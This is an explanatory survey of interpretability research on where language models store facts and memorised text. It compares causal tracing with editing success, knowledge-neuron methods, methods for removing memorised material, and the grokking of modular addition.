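Each layer contributes exactly half of the total change in d, but the probability rises by about 10 percentage points when either layer is restored alone and by 48 when both are. Restoring several layers at once can therefore make a band of layers look much more important than its individual layers when the effect is measured by probability. A layer that lowered d by 2 would be hard to detect, because the probability would fall only from 1.8% to 0.2%. Zhang and Nanda observed both problems in real models and recommend measuring the difference between logits.

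### Tracing scores and edit success

Meng and colleagues found that, on average over many facts, tracing effects and edit success were both highest in roughly the same layers. The two could still differ for individual facts, because one fact may trace to layer 3 and another to layer 18. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could state correctly. Many of these facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

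For each fact and layer, they calculated two numbers:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

edit success = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The first formula uses the probability of the true answer, and the second uses the probability of the new, false answer. If the true answer has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after restoration, the tracing effect is 0.5. The researchers restored five MLP layers at a time and used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time.

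If facts are easiest to overwrite where the model stores them, the tracing effect and edit success should rise together. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

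The choice of layer probably explains so much of the variation in success mainly because edits to the last layer fail. ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer the researchers tested, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the high success rate is itself a problem for the inference, because edits worked at layers where tracing had found little. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, and when the researchers measured success on reworded prompts or on neighbouring subjects.

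One possible objection is that tracing concerns the old fact, whereas ROME writes a new one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit:

- making the true answer less likely
- making the true answer more likely
- making the model give the answer it gives when noise obscures the subject
- making the model give the true answer despite the noise, which they call Fact Forcing

Fact Forcing is the task most like tracing, because both use the same noisy input and aim to recover the true answer. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. The relationship was clearest for Fact Forcing with ordinary training of one or five layers, where tracing explained about another 3%.

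### Editing places chosen at random

Wang and Veitch (2025) asked in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* whether edits work better at places that a localisation method selects than at random ones. They studied truthfulness, a broad behaviour, rather than single facts. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

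An earlier method trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a fixed vector to each selected head's output to push the model towards true answers. Wang and Veitch repeated this with random sets of 16 heads, which did much worse than the selected ones. The selected heads may have done better because they encode truthfulness. But the method derives its vectors from the same activations as its probes, so it may instead produce poor edits for heads whose probes are inaccurate.

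To make a fairer comparison, they used training to find the best edit they could for each set of heads. In each layer, the edit adds this vector to the residual stream:

(a·o) × (W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

Here o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and W₁ to W₃₂ are the weights that carry those outputs into the stream. Training finds the values of a and the b's that most favour truthful answers over false ones, with every b set to zero except those of the chosen heads.

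With these edits, changing only the 16 selected heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training it without any restriction on the heads. Random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the unrestricted training, although probes on those five heads were not accurate. The selected heads were slightly better only on multiple-choice tests, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than the text it writes.

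The single-head edits write through one head, but their strength, a·o, can depend on every head in the layer. Truthfulness may also be easier to influence from many places than a particular fact is. Even so, the experiment shows why editing studies need random controls, since the selected heads would have looked special without the optimised edits at random heads.

### Neurons for grammar, and neurons for wordings

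Dai and colleagues' attribution method is meant to find the neurons that express a fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammar instead. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "that" would be wrong. One neuron scored highly for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". The method thus traced a rule of grammar to two neurons, fewer than it typically finds for a fact. Switching off these neurons changed the words' probabilities noticeably but seldom changed which word BERT chose, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%.

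A high attribution score therefore does not show that a neuron stores facts, although MLP neurons could hold both facts and grammar. Niu and colleagues go further and argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of their evidence is that ROME edits often work in only one direction, which Meng and colleagues had already noticed. In GPT-2 XL, edits such as making Rome the capital of Canada worked on the original statement in at least 96% of cases, but only about a quarter also worked in reverse, when the model had to name the country from its new capital. About half of the edits still worked in a test that replaced words with synonyms.

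A person would regard these as different ways of stating one fact, so the edits did not change everything they should have. They are weaker evidence about storage, because a model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". An edit could then change one without changing the other.

Even without reversing a question, a new wording can change which neurons the method finds. The filter that Dai and colleagues applied hid any disagreement between wordings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured that disagreement:

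consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

Suppose three wordings lead to the neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}. Only one of these eight neurons recurs, so the consistency is 1/8.

They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. Under all three attribution methods they tried, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. These shares depend on the threshold, and a different rule gave 53%, 70% and 70%. Even the facts that passed the fixed threshold scored only 0.16 to 0.25 on average, so most of their neurons appeared for just one wording.

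Chen and colleagues then erased the neurons for one wording of each fact in LLaMA3-8B. On a scale where 1 is complete success, erasing an inconsistent fact scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on others. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. They conclude that these neurons are specific to the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects the right ones for each question. The results would also fit a model that stores a fact once but uses different neurons to process each wording, or one that stores several copies.

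### Changing an answer without changing the store

Defenders of tracing can accept most of these results. An edit succeeds if it changes any stage that the answer must pass through, so a successful edit in a layer with a weak tracing effect does not prove the trace wrong. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that builds up over several others, and that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which internal values carry information about the answer in a particular run.

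However, anyone who accepts this defence can no longer use ROME's success to confirm that the edited layer stored the fact, as the original argument did.

An edit can succeed at a stage that does not hold the fact by itself. Suppose a network places landmarks in Seattle or Paris in two stages. Stage 1 gives each landmark a code of two numbers. Stage 2 takes the dot product of the code with the weights w = (1, 0), and answers "Seattle" if the result is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. To make the network place the Space Needle in Paris, we can either change its code in stage 1 to (−1, 1) or change w in stage 2 to (0, −1).

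| Landmark | Original code | Before editing | Stage 1 edited | Stage 2 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | 1, Seattle | −1, Paris | −1, Paris |
| Pike Place Market | (1, −1) | 1, Seattle | 1, Seattle | 1, Seattle |
| Eiffel Tower | (−1, 1) | −1, Paris | −1, Paris | −1, Paris |

Each edit changes the answer for the Space Needle and leaves the answers for the other landmarks unchanged. Tracing doesn't distinguish the stages either. If we replace the Space Needle with the Eiffel Tower and then restore the original output of either stage, the score returns to 1.

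Yet neither stage holds the fact by itself. You cannot tell from the codes alone which number represents the city or which sign means Seattle, and w contains nothing about any landmark. Reversing the signs of all the codes and of w would leave every answer the same.

Unlike the other edit, the edit to stage 2 leaves the Space Needle's old code in place, so another component that reads the first number could still recover "Seattle". *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes a similar argument about language models. It proposes that edits should be most robust at the stage that looks up a fact, because an attacker might find another way to extract knowledge that remains in the model's internal vectors.

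### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows in advance where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers usually have to check one localisation method against another. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing the location before the model learned the facts. They continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the weights available for this purpose. Details about a group could change only the weights assigned to it. Ordinary text could change any weight.

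The researchers then used existing methods to remove the details of three groups, and checked whether these methods changed the target weights. They scored every weight by how much, or in what direction, a method changed it. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen target weight scored higher than a randomly chosen weight from outside the target set. This chance is 0.5 for a method that changes weights indiscriminately and 1 for a perfectly targeted one.

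For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, while a method that the researchers had given the true location scored 0.915. Yet judged by the model's answers, the existing method had removed the addresses nearly as well. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, was also imprecise, even within the components it edited.

Boglioni and colleagues next trained the models on details of other people and asked for the removed addresses again. The models produced many of the addresses removed by the less successful methods, and the fewest of those removed by the method given their location in the model. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method prevented recovery equally well.

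This is unusually direct evidence that a method can change a model's answers without targeting the weights that learned them. But the setup is artificial, because nothing in ordinary training would confine a fact to randomly scattered weights. Knowing the location may also be less useful than this experiment suggests. Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that restricting changes to the true region did not always give a better balance between forgetting the target and keeping other knowledge.

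### Comparing like with like

A stronger test would compare the results of reading, intervening and editing on the same set of facts and the same kind of unit. No study up to August 2026 appears to have done this rigorously, and most have compared only two of the three. Hase and colleagues compared intervening with editing. Sharma and Le compared reading with intervening for demographic information, and found that it was highly readable in early layers while interventions had most of their effect in later ones.

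Such a test could use each method to select the same share of MLP neurons, say 1%. Researchers would choose one set by how well a probe can read the fact from it, another by how strongly patching it changes the answer, and a third by how well the fact can be edited there. They would compare each set with random sets of the same size, use several wordings of every fact, and optimise all the edits in the same way. They would then repeat the comparison with larger and smaller sets.

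If the three sets largely coincided and random sets did much worse, that would be strong evidence that those neurons have a special role in storing the fact. If random sets did just as well for editing but not for reading or patching, successful edits with that many neurons would be little evidence of where the fact is stored. Each method must be limited to the same number of neurons, because a ROME edit can alter the outgoing weights of every neuron in a layer, whereas a probe may read only ten. If researchers planted the facts in advance, they could also check all three sets against the true location.

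## Can memorised material be removed without losing general ability?

A language model that recites a page of a novel may rebuild it word by word, using the same abilities it uses to write any other English sentence and relying on memory only for the words it could not have guessed. On this view, recitation depends on cues throughout the text and on much of the network that the model uses for other writing, so removing it would damage the model's general command of language. This is the main challenge to methods such as the curvature edit, which stopped OLMo-2 from reciting most memorised passages while leaving logical reasoning largely intact.

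### Reciting with ordinary language ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, defended this view by comparing two copies of a model that differed only in whether they had seen certain texts. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training one copy of each on its usual data as a control. They trained the other copy on the same data, but inserted new passages at regular intervals, taken from web pages published after the original training data was collected. They also made a second version of each passage by shuffling its tokens.

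With 128 texts in each training step, a model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a natural passage it had seen once, and 5 tokens of a shuffled one. When passages were repeated, later and better versions of a model memorised longer stretches than earlier versions, and natural passages were usually easier to memorise than shuffled ones. Word order should not have mattered so much if a model simply stored a list of tokens under a unique label.

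Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to find out what each recited token depended on. They replaced the vector at one prompt token in one layer with a vector from unrelated text, and checked whether the next recited token changed. Many recited tokens stayed the same whichever vector was replaced, especially later in the passage. These tokens depended instead on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. The model might therefore memorise only some of the tokens and fill in the rest as it would in any text. However, replacing one vector at a time can miss a cue present at several positions, because the remaining copies can compensate.

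In another test, they copied internal values from the model that had memorised the passages into the control, using Pythia models with 160 million weights. The control already predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens correctly. For the others, the researchers asked whether the control's own layers could do the work if they received the right input. For an MLP layer, they measured how often the control produced the memorised token under three conditions:

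- p_none: they copied the values around the layer, but not its input or output
- p_in: they also copied the layer's input, and the control's own weights processed it
- p_out: they copied the layer's output instead

They combined these in a ratio:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If the three rates are 10%, 40% and 60%, R is 30/50, or 0.6. An R of 1 would mean that a layer trained without the passage worked as well as the layer trained with it. R was above 0.5 in most MLP and attention layers. It fell to about 0.3 in a few early layers, where the model probably stored some of the memorised information.

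These results show that recitation uses general language ability, but they are weaker evidence that memories cannot be removed. The two models started from the same weights and trained on nearly the same data, so most of their layers should behave alike even if a small set of differences holds all the memories. The control had the same general training without the passages, so it is an example of what successful removal would produce. The difficulty is to find a similar model without training it separately. When Huang and colleagues call memorised information "distributed", they mean mainly that its cues are spread over many tokens of the text, but the weights that respond to those cues could still be few.

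Their tests of removal methods are more worrying in practice. They took 50-token passages that the 125-million-weight GPT-Neo model could recite after a 50-token prompt, and applied three existing removal methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the passage less likely, sparse fine-tuning changes only a small share of the weights, and neuron pruning switches off selected neurons. They then lengthened or shortened the prompts, or replaced words with similar ones. The table shows how many of the 50 tokens the model still recited, on average.

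| Removal method | Original prompt | Longer or shorter prompts | Prompts with a word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56% when the researchers tried the altered prompts. Part of the increase is because they tried about a thousand variants of each prompt and counted the best result, but someone trying to extract private text could do the same. Pruning was more resistant to the altered prompts, though the pruned model often repeated itself when given one.

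### Memorised answers built on reasoning

It is hard to tell which words of natural text a model memorised and which it worked out. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) made the distinction sharper by training small transformers on reasoning tasks in which some of the answers were wrong. In one task, the model trained to add four-digit numbers on 40,000 sums, 5% of which had an answer with every digit wrong. In the other, it had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" by combining two facts stated in the training data, in this case that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen.

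The addition model learned the rule first. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen those correct answers. It later switched to the wrong answers, but it went on computing the correct ones. When Du and colleagues translated the residual stream into digits after the third of the model's four layers, they got the correct first digit about half of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. After the last layer, they almost always got the memorised digit.

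To compare how the network produced the two kinds of answer, they extracted a circuit for each with edge attribution patching. This method scores the links between components, such as the link from an attention head to a later MLP layer. For every link, it estimates how the answer's score would change if the link carried a value from a different example:

effect of link ≈ (change in the value) · (gradient of the score with respect to the value)

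The dot is a dot product, since the value is a vector. The estimate avoids running the model separately for every link. Du and colleagues scored the links once on training examples with wrong labels and once on unseen examples with correct answers. They then kept enough links to preserve 90% to 99% of the full network's effect on the answer's score.

The circuit for general answers appeared to lie largely inside the circuit for memorised ones. The researchers conclude that the network memorises by adding to its reasoning rather than bypassing it. However, the memorising circuit for addition took up a very large share of the network's links, and a circuit that large would contain most of any other circuit by chance. If it included 90% of all links, for example, we would expect it to include about 90% of a random selection. A comparison with random circuits of the same size would help show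 whether the overlap is greater than chance.

The questions about people allowed a better test. A model that has memorised a wrong answer could go straight from the question to that answer without working out that Adam's mentor is Drew. Du and colleagues used probes to find the directions in the residual stream that identified the intermediate person, such as Drew, and erased those directions. This substantially lowered the probability the model gave to its memorised answers, especially when the erasure was in layer 2. The probability of correct answers to new questions fell more. The memorised answers therefore depended partly on the intermediate step of the reasoning.

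For addition, the team traced memories to small changes in individual neurons. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most to this error had an activation of 2.07 on that sum before the network memorised it, and 0.18 afterwards. The neuron's response to other sums kept broadly the same pattern, so the network had learned the exception without changing its general method of addition.

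This suggests that one could remove the exceptions and keep the rule, and another of their experiments supports the idea. They replaced the activations of the finished network's MLP neurons with those from an earlier version that had learned to add but had not yet memorised the errors. Recall of the wrong answers fell sharply, while accuracy on new sums rose to 100%. Memorised answers relied on the general procedure, but not the other way round. If the circuit for reasoning does lie inside the circuit for memorisation, one would want to remove the rest of the memorisation circuit.

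The replacement was possible only because the network learned the rule before it memorised the exceptions, so there was an earlier version without them. Networks trained on ordinary text may not learn in this order. When Ghosal and colleagues repeated a set of children's stories during training, the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones fell together. There was no point when the model had finished learning to write stories but had not yet begun to memorise the repeated ones.

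### Dividing a network's neurons

Without an earlier version of the network, one could try to sort its neurons into those used for the rule and those used for memorised answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tried this on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained two-layer networks on half of all possible sums, with random wrong answers for up to 80% of the training sums.

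They ranked the neurons by two scores. One uses the fact that networks that solve this task tend to give each neuron weights that rise and fall in a regular wave across the 113 numbers. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the different frequencies in a neuron's outgoing weights, the score is:

periodicity = Σ fₖ⁴ / (Σ fₖ²)²

This is the participation ratio turned upside down and applied to frequencies instead of components. It is high when a neuron's weights follow only a few frequencies. The other score assumes nothing about waves:

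strength = (largest outgoing weight) × f(largest weight from the first number + largest weight from the second)

Here f is the neuron's activation function, and "largest" means largest in absolute value. The product is roughly the most the neuron could contribute to any answer. For addition, largely the same neurons were important by both scores.

Liu and Lu formed the generalising set by adding neurons from the highest-ranked down and keeping the set that was most accurate on sums held back from training. They formed the memorising set by adding neurons from the lowest-ranked up until these alone could reproduce a chosen share of the wrong answers. In sufficiently wide networks, the two sets shared no neurons.

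The generalising set was only moderately successful. It did better than the whole network on unseen sums, mainly when few of the training answers were wrong. The memorising set reproduced the wrong answers well because the researchers kept adding neurons until it did. This shows that low-ranked neurons are enough to reproduce the errors, but the same neurons may also help apply the rule, so the separation may not be clean.

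Liu and Lu kept every neuron but reduced its weights to their single strongest frequency. This filter gave near-perfect accuracy on unseen sums, even in networks trained on sums with 80% wrong answers. The discarded frequencies alone could still reproduce most of the wrong answers but were of little use for new sums. Applying the filter only to the generalising neurons gave a much smaller gain than applying it to the whole network. The rule was evidently spread over so many neurons that removing the memorising ones also removed part of it.

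A similar filter on a transformer kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the weights that produce the model's final output. Recall of the wrong answers dropped from 100% to 36.8%, accuracy on unseen sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and accuracy on the correctly labelled training sums fell only from 100% to 98.1%.

Filtering by frequency thus separated the memories from the rule well, but pruning neurons did not. A researcher who had tried only pruning would have concluded that the two were inseparable. The filter works because mathematicians know what a solution to modular addition looks like, but nobody can say in advance what pattern of weights corresponds to knowing English. The curvature edit tries to find suitable directions without such knowledge, and its side effects on arithmetic suggest that it finds them only approximately.

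### No single layer to remove

In the image classifiers that Maini and colleagues studied, memories were spread across many layers, which complicates removal. In language models, researchers have located facts in early, middle and late layers, and verbatim text mainly in early ones.

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) trained four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels. To find out which layers held the wrong labels, they swapped layers with those of a copy trained on the correct labels. In a second test, they reset layers to their state before this training and retrained them only on correctly labelled examples.

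To check these methods, the researchers let training on the noisy task change only two chosen layers, then tested whether each method could identify them. Swapping and retraining nearly always identified them, while probes and a gradient-based method picked out a correct layer only a little over 60% of the time. The check favours swapping and retraining because they also treat the network layer by layer, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on a probe alone.

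Changing any single layer usually made the model forget less than 15% as many wrong labels as changing all twelve. When Dankers and Titov examined two tasks closely in one model, they had to change between seven and ten layers to make it forget all the wrong labels. Early layers mattered most for judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the first and middle layers mattered most for film reviews. The better a model generalised on a task, the more its later layers contributed to memorising the exceptions.

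Removing a single layer therefore cannot erase a model's memories in general. But memories spread over ten layers may still be separate from general ability within each layer, as they largely were in the networks that Liu and Lu filtered.

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, can produce the same memorised image through very different activations. If we prune the neurons active for one prompt, another prompt may still produce the image through the remaining neurons. The altered prompts that recovered text from GPT-Neo may have worked in a similar way, although Huang and colleagues did not compare the neurons involved. In either case, a removal method may pass a test with the original prompt but leave other ways to retrieve the memorised material.

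### Building the separation into training

If memories are hard to separate after training, one could instead train the model so that they are easy to remove. Ghosal and colleagues first showed that how hard they are to remove depends on what the model has memorised. They trained a language model with 344 million weights on children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times each. In a second run, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorised material and switch them off.

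One method scores neurons by integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues did for facts. It was highly effective at removing the random strings but not very effective at removing the natural stories. The other method removed some of both but did more damage to the model. With either method, removing natural stories harmed the model's predictions of new text more than removing random strings did.

Ghosal and colleagues give a mathematical reason why natural text might become entangled with general ability. In a simplified linear network, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose a repeated story activates one feature of its own and three that many stories share, all with a strength of 1, and training has to raise one output by 1. If only the story's own feature contributes, it needs a weight of 1, which gives a sum of 1. If all four features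 contribute equally, each needs a weight of ¼, and the squares add up to only ¼. Gradient descent therefore tends to spread the memory over the shared features too. In practice, training on other stories would counteract some of these changes, because those stories use the same features. The proof covers only the simplified network and makes further assumptions, including that the weights for general ability are small.

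Ghosal and colleagues tried to keep memorised material separate from general ability during training. They divided each MLP layer into memorisation neurons, whose weights only repeated stories could change, and general neurons, whose weights only the other stories could change. The model was worse at predicting new stories even with all its neurons switched on, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, which also contain useful information about language. Switching off the memorisation neurons made its predictions even worse, and the damage grew as training went on.

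The second failure is surprising because general text never changed the memorisation neurons, so they stored no general knowledge. But they were active whenever the model read general text, and the general neurons adapted to their output. Suppose the right output for some text is 1 and the memorisation neurons contribute 0.3. The general neurons learn to supply the other 0.7. When we switch off the memorisation neurons, the output falls to 0.7.

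Memorization Sinks, their version of example-tied dropout, avoids both problems. The always-active neurons learn from every text, including the repeated ones, and the rest form a pool of "sink" neurons. Each text has an ID that determines which sink neurons are active, so a repeated text always activates the same ones. In the small-scale tests, the pool made up 30% of the neurons in each MLP layer, and each text activated 30% of the pool. There were far fewer sink neurons than texts, so each sink neuron was active for many texts.

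The shared neurons can memorise too, but the method relies on them forgetting. Between two appearances of a story, the model trains on many others, which partly overwrite what the shared neurons retained of it. The story's sink neurons are inactive for most of that time, so they retain more. When the story reappears, the sink neurons already predict much of it, which leaves a smaller error for the shared neurons to correct. The shared neurons also can't come to depend on particular sink neurons, because different ones are active for different texts.

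Switching off the sinks in the small model raised its loss on repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The researchers trained their largest model, with 1.7 billion weights, on 2 billion tokens, mostly general web text with 5,000 children's stories mixed in. With its sinks removed, this model predicted new stories at least as well as a model that had seen each story only once, so it kept the benefit of repetition.

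Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, so up to half of the memorisation may have remained. The method also depends on recognising repeated texts. It tolerated wrong identification numbers in 10% of repetitions, but worked much less well when half of them were wrong. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether altered prompts or other attacks could still extract the stories. Also, 2 billion tokens is very little training by current standards.

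### Different material, different answers

The two sides have mostly studied different material. Removal after training has worked best on random labels and random strings. These share little with anything else the network learns, so the network has to add something specific to store them, and researchers can remove that addition if they find the right directions. Even in these cases, success depended on special information, such as an earlier version of the network or the mathematical form of the rule.

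The case for entanglement is strongest for repeated natural text, because a model that writes well can already predict many of the words. A removal method that left the model's language ability intact would also leave some of what looks like memory. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, even a perfect method would leave the model able to produce the quarter of recited tokens that the control could also predict. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as removal. The sensible target is for the model to behave as if it had never seen the text, which is easier to achieve than making it unable to produce any of it.

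Memorization Sinks would probably leave well-known facts in the shared neurons, along with grammar and other regularities, because each such fact appears in thousands of different texts. The curvature edit reduced performance on closed-book questions and affected rare facts most. Losing rare facts may be the aim when deleting private details, but it is a drawback when the aim is only to stop a model from reciting copyrighted books.

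One experiment could test these explanations together. Researchers would add four kinds of material to one model's training data: random strings, shuffled passages, natural passages, and invented facts stated in many ways. They would adjust the number of repetitions until the model recalled each kind equally well, and train a control model on the same data without the added material. They would then apply each removal method to one kind of material at a time, test recall with many altered prompts, and compare recall and general ability with the control's.

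The control would also let the researchers distinguish entangled memories from ones that are merely hard to find. They could reset a limited share of the first model's weights to their values in the control, choosing the weights that best reduced recall, and compare the result with resetting a random share of the same size. If resetting 1% of the weights removed the natural passages without harming the model's general ability, the memories would be separable, and existing methods would be targeting the wrong weights. If removing random strings required resetting 1% of the weights but removing natural passages required 30%, and smaller resets damaged the model's language before they stopped it reciting the passages, that would be strong evidence of entanglement.

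## Does learning a general rule concentrate knowledge or spread it?

One rule can replace thousands of memorised answers, so we might expect a network to need fewer of its parts once it has learned the rule. The best-understood case is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and learns the rule behind them only much later. Researchers have worked out in detail how one such network computes its answers, and its rule is very compact by one measure but widely spread by another.

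### A rule that arrives late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. One table was division modulo 97, where every number is a remainder from 0 to 96. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the rest.

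The network got almost all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised before about 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to do as well on equations it had never seen. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered this delayed generalisation after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

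The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a task about combining permutations, when the training set covered 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose roughly together. For one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

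The delay alone is no evidence of where a network stores its knowledge. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the same delay in linear regression and other methods that have no layers of neurons. Researchers have to examine the internal parts of a trained network to find out where the rule is.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for addition modulo 113, the task that Liu and Lu later used to separate memorised answers from a rule. Their network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through that training set.

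The network places the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/p, where p is the modulus. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a total beyond a full turn wraps round by itself. The score for each possible answer c is, apart from a separate multiplier for each frequency:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score at every frequency. For example, if p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the sum is 7, which is 2 on a clock with five hours.

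| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score from k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the first frequency alone, the right answer scores 0.69 higher than the closest-scoring wrong answers, and with both frequencies it scores 2.5 higher. Extra frequencies matter much more when p is 113, because any single frequency then gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998. For k = 14, these are the answers that differ from the right one by 8. They score −0.990 for k = 35, so adding that frequency rules them out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

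The network has no component that adds angles directly. Instead, it represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and uses two identities from school trigonometry. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, then:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

In the example with k = 1, A is 216° and B is 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°, the position of the number 2.

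The identities require products of values that come from different numbers. Attention heads can supply these, because a head multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the numbers in the question. Two of the four heads did this, while the other two mainly amplified the signal. The MLP neurons completed the cosine and sine of A + B. The last step compares the result with the angle C of each possible answer:

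cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

For a given answer, cos C and sin C never change, so the network can keep them as fixed weights in its output.

### Five frequencies, hundreds of neurons

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its predictions clearly worse. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, although the loss was already close to zero. Blocking the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines from the MLP layer to the output raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies varied between networks.

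The rule is therefore concentrated in a few frequencies but spread over many neurons. The network uses only five of 56 frequencies. Of its 512 MLP neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency each, an average of about 87 neurons per frequency. If the five frequencies mattered equally, and so did the 433 neurons, the participation ratio would be 5 by frequency and 433 by neuron. The rule is also spread across every stage of the network, from the vectors that represent the numbers to the output weights, and no stage could do the addition alone.

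A memorised sum, by contrast, is a single entry in a table of 113 rows and 113 columns, and describing an isolated entry as a combination of waves takes every frequency in equal strength. Nanda and colleagues therefore expected the memorised solution to be spread over the frequencies, so that removing five of them would hardly affect it. The general rule uses waves of only a few frequencies, but each wave affects every sum in the table. So whether learning the rule concentrates knowledge or spreads it depends on whether we measure across frequencies or across sums.

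Frequencies are not the right unit for every rule either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that the number of dominant frequencies falls as networks learn modular addition, but that a different measure tracks their progress in multiplication better. A likely reason is that the waves for multiplication are regular only when the numbers are put in a different order. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 3, 1, and we can multiply two of these numbers by adding their exponents. A wave that is regular along the sequence 2, 4, 3, 1 looks irregular along 1, 2, 3, 4. Researchers may therefore need to know a good deal about a rule before they can see that a network stores it compactly.

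### Why the memorised answers disappear

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they looked for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did using only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised and made no use of the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it developed the general rule, relying more and more on those frequencies, but still answered new sums poorly. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in the next phase, when the network dropped the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that had hampered the general method until then.

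The network sheds its memories because of weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights:

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

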